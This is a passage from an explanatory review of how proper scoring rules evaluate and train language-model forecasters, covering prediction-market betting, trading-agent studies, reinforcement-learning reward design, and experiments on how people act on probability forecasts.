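The third term in the formula grows with the stake. A trader who buys all the contracts offered at 50 cents has to pay more for further ones, and in this example the profit is gone once the average price reaches 60 cents. Some older prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a mathematical rule. There, moving the price all the way to the forecast costs as much as the divergence, which leaves the trader with only the score gap, an expected loss of 0.16. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a small bet barely moves the price, so a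 model can profit even if it is less accurate than the market.

### Which side to take and how much to stake

In a yes-or-no market, a "yes" contract earns the true probability minus the price on average. If the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%, the average profit is 10 cents per contract, whether the model's forecast is 51% or 99%. Any forecast above 50% gives a positive expected profit before costs, but only a forecast between 50% and 70%, which is closer to the truth than the price is, would beat the market's Brier score on average. Hubáček and Šír made the same point about traders and market makers.

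The size of the disagreement matters when the trader has to divide money among several bets. Suppose four unrelated contracts each cost 50 cents, and the model gives the wrong side a slightly higher probability on three of them.

| | Forecast | True probability | Profit from one contract | Profit from 2(p − q) contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 44% | −0.060 | −0.002 |
| Second | 52% | 44% | −0.060 | −0.002 |
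| Third | 52% | 44% | −0.060 | −0.002 |
| Fourth | 70% | 65% | +0.150 | +0.060 |
| Total | | | −0.030 | +0.053 |

The model has a better expected Brier score than the market over the four contracts, although it picks the right side of the price only once. Betting the same amount on each contract would lose money, but betting in proportion to the model's disagreement with the market price would make money. A developer who counted only how often the model was on the right side would reject it. The result would reverse for a model that was most wrong where it disagreed most with the market, because it would bet the most on those contracts.

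With three or more outcomes, knowing which side of the price a forecast falls on is not enough to choose a good bet, even for one event. Suppose the prices of three candidates are 10, 89 and 1 cents, the model's forecasts are 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The model beats the market's Brier score because it gives the second candidate a lower probability. But it differs most from the market on the first candidate, by 51 points, and buying that contract loses 5 cents on average. The proper bet also stakes heavily against the second candidate and makes 0.72 overall on average.

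Gu and colleagues prove that the proper bet has a positive expected profit whenever the forecast beats the market on the chosen strictly proper score, provided the bet moves the price little enough. Any strategy that differs nontrivially from it loses money in some of these cases. They also prove that only strictly proper scores have such a betting strategy. A developer who knows that a model beats the market's expected Brier score therefore knows there is a way to profit from it in a liquid market, whereas a better hit rate doesn't guarantee this.

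### Why Kelly betting fails with miscalibrated forecasts

The best-known rule for sizing bets comes from John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a "yes" contract whose price q is below the forecast p, a Kelly bettor stakes this fraction of her wealth:

(p − q) / (1 − q)

The rule assumes that p is the true probability. At a price of 50 cents, she bets 20% of her wealth if the forecast is 60% and 80% if it is 90%. Suppose the true probability is 60%, so that both forecasts put her on the more likely side, and she wins six bets out of ten. Starting with $100, she ends with $122 if she followed the 60% forecasts and $5.44 if she followed the 90% forecasts.

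A bettor using the exaggerated forecasts would see her average wealth grow by 16% per bet, but all of that growth would come from rare winning streaks, and most bettors would go nearly broke. Calibration therefore matters far more to someone who reinvests her winnings than to someone who stakes a small fixed amount.

A Kelly bettor's average logarithmic growth in wealth equals the model's log score minus the market's, because her wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. In the example, the difference is −0.29 per bet. A single forecast of 100% that proves wrong reduces her wealth to zero and makes the model's log score infinitely bad.

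When Gu and colleagues simulated Kelly betting on real forecasts, it lost essentially the whole stake for 17 of the 18 models and prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol it gained over 1,200%, but the uncertainty range is so wide that the figure means little. The test may make Kelly betting look worse than it is, because the paper's formula divides by 1 − q, where q is the market price, whichever side the bettor takes. A bet against the event should divide by q. If the market price is 90 cents and the forecast is 50%, the paper's formula would stake four times the bettor's wealth instead of 44% of it.

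### The 2026 models

The 18 entries, some of which are the same model with different prompts, made 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Gu and colleagues simulated bets at the prices available at the time, assuming the bets would not move those prices. The first three columns of the table use the Brier-based proper bet and are percentages of the money staked. The last column shows the return from betting the same amount on every contract, calculated from published differences between the strategies.

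| | Score gap | Divergence | Return, proper bet | Return, equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +10.2 | +15.8 | +25.9 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (prompt B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 | −2.7 |
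| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −3.5 |

Five of the 18 entries (the first four in the table and Gemini 3.1 Pro with another prompt) clearly beat the market's score, by 0.003 to 0.008 on average. In 2025, GPT-5 only tied with the market and lost money. The best 2026 models would have made a little money even with equal bets, so better forecasts probably explain part of the change. Most of their simulated profit came from betting more when their forecasts differed more from the market's. The two tests cover different contracts, so their results can't be compared exactly.

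A model does not profit merely by diverging from the market price. If it diverged at random, its bets would break even before costs, and its score gap would on average cancel its divergence. Qwen 3.5+ comes close to this pattern, with a divergence of 64.0, a score gap of −58.4 and a return that is not clearly different from zero. GPT-5.5 is a better example of a less accurate model with useful information, because the 95% interval for its return runs from +2.3% to +33.3%.

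Calibration error did not predict profit well. In a separate comparison of mostly older models, GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.013 and lost 4.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.011 and gained 17.5%. DeepSeek R1's error was far larger, at 0.100, but it lost only 5.4%. The models were not all tested on the same contracts, because they came out at different times. A model can be well calibrated by staying near the market price, but this leaves it little basis for trading.

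GPT-5.2 and six similar models chose the right side over half the time when their forecasts were close to the market price, but less than 30% of the time when they were 50 points away. Betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price therefore puts the most money on their least reliable forecasts. In Gu and colleagues' simulations of models that do worse than the market, bets based on the log score lost less than bets based on the Brier score.

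Bets with a low hit rate can still make money, however. When Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the market by at least 90 points, they were right only 2.9% of the time, yet those bets returned a profit of 76%. The contracts cost so little that a few wins more than covered the losses. Similarly, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026, when "yes" cost 98 cents and "no" cost 5. It had detected that the market priced more than three inches as likelier than more than two, which is impossible. The total stayed below two inches, and "no" paid back twenty times its price. A contract at price q breaks even if it wins a fraction q of the time, so a hit rate shows whether bets were profitable only when compared with the prices paid.

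### Twenty-six days on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 of real money to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours the agent made new forecasts and moved its positions towards the size of the Brier-based bet. It made 1,605 forecasts, completed 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and ended with $360.67.

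One of its better trades was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. "Yes" cost 66 cents after news coverage of a recent order. The agent cut its forecast from about 77% to 31% after finding that the president had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count. It bought "no" at 37 cents, sold some contracts as their price rose and held the rest until the week ended without an order. The trade made $19.23, about an eighth of the pilot's total profit.

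The agent's return was +80.33%, or +24.2% without its three best and three worst trades, so a few trades accounted for much of the gain. Its win rate was 50.9%, but we can't tell from that whether it had any skill without knowing the prices it paid. Its annualized Sharpe ratio was 3.35. By the earlier rule of thumb, the standard error of that ratio over 26 days is about 3.7, which is larger than the ratio itself. The paper's 90% interval, from 0.90 to 6.12, looks too narrow.

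The researchers present the pilot as a check that their bets can still make money after real fees and gaps between buying and selling prices, and they do not claim it proves lasting profit. It is weak evidence even of that, because a $200 account hardly moves prices. A trader with $200,000 would have used up the best offers in many of these markets.

### What a trading account's profit can hide

In trading contests, models compete with real money, and the results are easy to misread. According to FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*, models in a contest called Alpha Arena lost about a third of their money in two weeks of trading US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that, in one round, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falls, and Qwen took large risks with borrowed money. When strategies differ this much, the direction of the market over two weeks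 can decide the ranking.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much of AI trading agents' returns comes from market exposure. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies through replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, in 91 runs. Wang estimated what each run would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to styles such as growth shares and recent winners. The remaining return is alpha, which could reflect skill at picking shares.

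No run had a statistically significant alpha, and market exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3.7% on average in 2022, when the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, but its portfolio moved about 0.3% for every 1% move in the market, which alone would explain a small loss. The agents also timed their changes in exposure badly. In 2020 they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low.

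Real skill could easily go undetected in a single run, because the standard error of its alpha was about 7 percentage points a year. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random company from the same sector. The agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The models were small or mid-size, so stronger ones might do better.

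A trader with good directional forecasts can still lose money by sizing stakes poorly. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling. Training made the classifications more accurate but lowered the cumulative trading return. They attribute the drop to a training goal that ignored risk and the size of price moves. The study tested only one small model trading one asset.

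A record of thousands of agents shows the same weakness in sizing. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents that the authors' company ran. In the first, 3,505 agents used real cryptocurrency to trade volatile "memecoins" for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts made money, and the median account lost about half its value, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made profit difficult. The second group traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly in practice accounts with live prices. It had lost $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 without fees.

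Agents in the second group typically took positions five times as large as the money backing them, however volatile the market was. The median position lost 0.11% in the calmest sixth of conditions and 0.98% in the most volatile sixth. Barton and colleagues found that the agents' entries were about equally good across these conditions, so they attribute the difference to how the agents sized their positions. They found no directional skill in either group. The futures agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

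Execution, meaning when and how an agent trades, can also hide a forecast's value. In the second group, 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, but the agents closed about half of those at a loss. A fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, though none of the exit rules the researchers tried made the group profitable. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar effect in a preliminary replay of prediction markets, where better rules for selecting and sizing bets improved results with the same forecaster.

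Small timing errors can create a profit that nobody could have earned. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and bet against them after bad ones. It made 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, because some headlines came out after the closing price at which the rule supposedly traded. It lost 0.07% per trade when it traded at the first opening price after each headline.

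Trading volume also affects the results. Arora and Malpani tested an agent running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on replays of four Kalshi events, with fees included. The agent lost $110.62 and a program that traded at random lost $5.13, mainly because the agent traded 25 times as many contracts. Per contract, the agent lost slightly less than the random trader, 5.3 cents compared with 6.2.

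Luck still affects the results after all these adjustments. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best model from the worst in 2026. Barton and colleagues ran identical setups on schedules fifteen minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second made $21.

An evaluator can learn more by repeating each run and scoring the forecasts separately from the stakes. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) did this with disguised futures data in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*. Over four rounds, agents built prediction models and staked virtual money on them. Each payout was the stake multiplied by a score for accuracy and originality. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, compared with 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better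 predictions explained most of Opus's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, while its lead over Kimi K3 came in roughly equal parts from better predictions, better staking and missing fewer rounds. An evaluator could not have separated these causes using the returns alone.

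## Training experiments with different scoring rules as the reward

A developer can also use a score as the reward in training, usually through reinforcement learning. The model makes forecasts, a program scores them against known outcomes, and training makes high-scoring forecasts more likely.

### How a reward changes a model

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each training question:

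1. The model writes several separate answers, often eight, each with its own reasoning and final probability.
2. A program scores each probability against the outcome.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is that answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

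Suppose a model makes four forecasts for a type of event that happens 60% of the time. The table shows each forecast's advantage under a Brier reward and its average advantage under a right-or-wrong reward, which is 1 if the forecast falls on the correct side of 50%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, average | Right-or-wrong, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
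| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 | +0.10 |

On any single question, the Brier reward is highest for a forecast of either 0% or 100%, depending on the outcome. Over many similar questions, the pulls toward these extremes largely cancel out, and the honest forecast of 60% receives the highest average reward. The right-or-wrong reward is the same for 60% and 80%, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the honest forecast.

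*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the correct label is known, a developer can train some models directly on a proper score instead of sampling answers. This reaches the same optimum without the random variation that sampling adds.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and overconfidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

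One version received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also stated its confidence q and received

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other sets of questions.

| | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
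| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term to the reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error on the trained task. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty in every answer. Its discrimination was 0.50, so its stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

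The researchers asked this version for its confidence only at test time, so its poor calibration is partly due to a lack of training in stating confidence. But right-or-wrong training also seems to have made calibration somewhat worse, because on the other tests this version had a higher calibration error than the untrained model, even though the two were about equally accurate. Prompting the trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

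A developer can also correct a model's confidence after training. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to evaluate the first one's answers, which reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on the other tests. In a separate experiment on mathematics, this second model matched the calibration of the model trained with a Brier term and had better discrimination, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. The drawback is that the developer must train and run two large models.

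In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading also teaches models to guess. If "I don't know" earns nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, will be right about once in 365 attempts. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

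They propose telling the model in each question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. The threshold t plays the same role as the shop owner's cost–loss ratio in the flood example, and a test could use several thresholds to represent different users.

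Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and training experiments suggest that models respond to them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

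The size of the penalty for wrong answers affects how often models decline to answer. *KARL* (2026) found that right-or-wrong rewards eliminated "I don't know" answers, while fixed rewards of 1 for right, 0 for declining and −1 for wrong often led models to decline every question. With those fixed rewards, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, which a weak model rarely is. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the advantages are zero, which may be why the models did not recover. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

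### Rewards that combine accuracy with calibration

When a model chooses its own answer and is rewarded only for calibration, it can get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

The combined reward from Damani and colleagues prevents this. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

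This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

Replacing the Brier term with the log score removes this guarantee. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The reward would therefore favor the wrong answer unless the model had an answer at least 65% likely to be right. Giving more weight to right answers would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the log score's penalty has no limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward works with any bounded proper score. The problem doesn't arise when someone else specifies the event and the model only states its probability, as in a yes-or-no forecast.

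Even the combined reward can discourage a model from attempting hard questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They compared three rewards:

- With a reward for right answers alone, the model became so overconfident that it scored worse than it would have by always stating 0% confidence.
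- With Damani and colleagues' combined reward, which Chandak and colleagues call "only Brier", calibration and accuracy both improved, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.
- With an extra point for each right answer, "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Accuracy improved further, and the calibration-based score was equally good.

The small reward for guessing explains the "Unknown" answers. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward under the second scheme is 0.05² = 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 it gets for "Unknown". The extra point for a correct answer raises this to 0.0525. The model still does best by stating its true confidence, because the extra point does not depend on the confidence it states.

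### How GRPO can distort a proper score

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When the reward is a proper scoring rule, this division can make the model overconfident.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the group's forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows each forecast's average advantage under a Brier reward.

| Forecast | Without division | With division |
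|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the 90% forecast gain the most, whereas without the division the honest forecast would. All four forecasts score fairly well when the event happens, so their rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.057. When the event does not happen, the high forecasts score much worse than the low ones, and the standard deviation is 0.168. Dividing by these standard deviations enlarges both the reward for high forecasts and the penalty for overconfidence, but it enlarges the reward about three times as much.

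Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that the division has the same effect as changing the outcome's true probability. Each outcome's probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example,

(0.7/0.057) / (0.7/0.057 + 0.3/0.168) ≈ 87%

so the model learns as if the event had an 87% chance. As its forecasts rise towards 87%, the difference between the two standard deviations grows, which raises the target further. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

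Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this feedback in two experiments with a log reward. The first used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, a very simple model ended up forecasting 1% or 99% in every category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect cells.

| Gene experiment | Calibration error | Discrimination | Hit rate |
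|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

The hit rate hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the problem. The comparison probably exaggerates the practical harm, because Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated the version with division late in training, well after its validation scores had started to fall.

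Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with real events and a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. During training, the division worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever of the two was the reward. The share of correct top choices did not change significantly. Most of the decline was in reliability, which is consistent with the division distorting the stated probabilities but not the ranking of outcomes.

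### One model trained on five proper scores

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters in training. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward, and used a version of GRPO without the division.

The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether US inflation would reach 4% in a particular report. Each came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, and 28.5% of the test events happened. Training took 200 steps of 32 questions each, and the model wrote eight answers to each question.

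Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), came from Buja and colleagues' adjustable family of proper scores. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to users who act at low probabilities, peaking at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight on thresholds between 30% and 70%. The table shows the test results, averaged over five answers per question. The best value in each of the first four columns is in bold. Answer length is in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes.

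| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **−0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.7511** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
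| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Always forecasting 28.5% would score 0.2038, and training on the Brier score raised the model's skill relative to that benchmark from 9% to 19%.

The model trained on Beta(8,8), a scoring rule for users who act near 50%, did worst of the five on the Brier score, log score and calibration error. It also did worst when Turtel and colleagues scored all five models by Beta(8,8) itself, so the training didn't produce the best model even for those users.

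Beta(8,8) may give a model too little to learn from. When an event does not happen, lowering the forecast from 20% to 5% reduces the Brier penalty by 3.75% of its maximum, but reduces the Beta(8,8) penalty by only 0.15% of its maximum. Most events in this dataset did not happen, so many good forecasts were in the low range, where Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes between them.

Beta(8,8) is also the closest of the five to a hit rate, which puts all its weight on a threshold of exactly 50% and gives no credit for moving a forecast from 20% to 5%. The result therefore suggests that training on a hit rate would produce poor probabilities. However, Turtel and colleagues did not train a model on a hit rate, and unlike a hit rate, Beta(8,8) is strictly proper.

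The differences among the other four rewards are less certain, because the main comparison used only one training run per reward. The researchers repeated the log and Brier runs three times each.

| Average of three runs | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

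The Brier-trained model no longer led on the Brier score or in discrimination. Log training still had the lower average calibration error, but the runs overlapped, ranging from 0.031 to 0.063 for log and from 0.059 to 0.073 for Brier. All six runs did better than the single Beta(8,8) run on both the Brier score and calibration error.

The ranking of the top four also depends on how the researchers sampled the answers. When they took only one answer per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score and log had the worst of the four. Beta(8,8) remained last of the five.

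Differences in answer length also make the rewards harder to compare. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, so the conditions did not use equal computing power. Beta(8,8) evidently did poorly despite its longer answers, but longer answers may have helped the Brier-trained model in its comparison with the log-trained one. The researchers also used the same training settings for every reward, and tuning them for each reward might change the ranking.

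Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of the improvements came from less bias (probabilities that are too high or too low on average), more information about the outcomes, and less noise (random variation in the forecasts). The Brier-trained model gained more information, while the log-trained model had less noise and less bias. This difference appeared in all three repeated runs.

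If this pattern holds elsewhere, someone who asks a model once might prefer log training, while someone who combines several answers, which reduces noise, might prefer Brier training. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. As expected, the Brier-trained model improved slightly more.

### Other forecasters trained on real outcomes

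Developers have often chosen the Brier score as the reward. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the Brier score made training more stable than the log score did. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier score is bounded, so one very bad forecast cannot dominate an update. Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk with the log score by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, which limits the worst score to −6.9. Their log-trained runs show no obvious instability.

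Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and tested it on questions from a forecasting tournament. The tournament uses a rescaled log score, on which always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training on the Brier score raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

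The tournament used for that test took place in the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran until December of that year. The model may therefore have learned from later events how some of the test questions turned out, even though it never saw those questions.

A proper score can also train a model to look for evidence. Ye and colleagues had GLM-4.5-Air search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates, and they rewarded each forecast based on its Brier score. On new questions, the share of the model's top choices that were correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors over all the options, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

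To separate better searching from better forecasting, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Either model's score improved by only about 0.015 when it used articles found by the trained model instead of articles found by the untrained model. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model still did much worse than the prediction market, with an average log score 0.40 lower.

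### Rewarding direction or profit

A developer building a trading model could reward it for profit instead. The simplest reward is the position x multiplied by the asset's next move y. Its expected value is

x × E[y]

so the model does best by taking the largest position allowed whenever it expects any move at all. Like the linear penalty on probabilities, this reward encourages exaggeration. The model would learn to predict the sign of the average move but not its size.

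Subtracting a risk penalty from the reward fixes this. Rewarding the model with the earlier trader's payoff, xy − x²/2, is equivalent to penalizing squared error, so it would teach the model to take positions equal to the average move it expects.

*Trading-R1* (2025) describes a more elaborate reward. The model chooses one of five calls, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and its reward depends on how the share's return compares with the market's. A call in the right direction earns more when the move is larger, after a deduction for trading costs. "Hold" earns a reward only if the share roughly matches the market. A call in the wrong direction loses more than an equally strong correct call earns.

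This design takes some account of the size of moves, but it also changes what a call means. Suppose moves are equally large in both directions and the penalty for a wrong call is twice the reward for a right one. "Buy" then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of beating the market is above two thirds, ignoring trading costs and the option to hold. That may suit one trader, but a user with different costs could not recover the model's probability from the call. The reward also has upper and lower limits, so a crash may bring no larger a penalty than a smaller fall that already reaches the lower limit.

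Training lowered the trading return of Jang, Kim and Zhang's Bitcoin model, perhaps because the reward depended only on the direction of price moves and not on their size.

Noise makes training on price moves difficult whichever reward the developer chooses. Suppose all moves are the same size and a model calls the direction of 52% of them correctly. Its average profit is 4% of a move per call, while the standard error after n independent calls is about 1/√n of a move. The average would reach two standard errors after 2,500 calls, or ten years of daily data on one asset.

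A model trained on event probabilities can still produce useful trades. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 110,000 events and averaged seven of its predictions. The averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.193, statistically indistinguishable from that of OpenAI's o1, but were better calibrated. Under a simple trading rule, they would have earned $127, compared with $92 for o1's. The researchers attribute the extra profit to calibration, but a simulated difference of $35 is modest evidence for that.

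## Experiments with people who act on forecasts

In the flood example, the shop owner always acts when the probability passes her threshold. Real people may use a different threshold or ignore the number, in which case better calibration doesn't help them. Researchers can test this by giving different groups the same forecast in different forms and comparing their decisions.

### Probabilities and recommendations in a road-salting game

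Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a game about icy roads. LeClerc (2014) describes the game in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the first experiment, 304 students ran a road maintenance company for 120 simulated nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%.

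Everyone saw a forecast temperature. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. For another group, a program used the correct threshold to recommend whether to salt. On half the nights the forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F, and on the other half by 6.5°F.

The table shows results for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Costs are nightly averages, calculated from the chance of freezing to remove the effect of luck.

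| | Cost, accurate forecasts | Cost, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,064 | $1,521 | 2.14 |
| With recommendation | $1,051 | $1,459 | 2.21 |
| With percentage | $1,015 | $1,355 | 2.58 |
| With days out of 100 | $1,013 | $1,320 | 2.82 |
| Best possible decisions | $924 | $1,000 | – |

Both groups given probabilities did significantly better than the group given only a temperature. The group given recommendations did not, although anyone who always followed them would have made the best possible decisions. Because the threshold was so low, most recommendations to salt came before nights without frost. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that such false alarms may be one reason people ignore weather warnings.

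Even the groups with probabilities used them poorly. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, less than any group spent, so by that standard the forecasts had negative value for every group, though the students did not know in advance how often it would freeze. Only two of the 155 students with probabilities mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Students who described using a percentage threshold put it at 31% on average. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, the percentage group failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the temperature-only group.

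In a second experiment, explaining how the program reached its recommendations did not significantly lower costs. In a third, students given both a recommendation and a probability spent $1,034 or $1,054 a night, depending on the format, compared with $1,121 for those given only a temperature. No group in that experiment was given probabilities alone, so we can't tell how much the recommendation added.

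Trust fell after the less accurate forecasts. LeClerc describes probabilities as a sort of insulation against distrust, but the evidence for this is mixed. Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more overall, but their trust did not fall significantly less when the forecasts got worse. Among students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to costs or trust. These students rated the accurate forecasts at 2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who saw the accurate forecasts first. A model whose early forecasts are inaccurate may therefore lose much of the benefit of stating its uncertainty.

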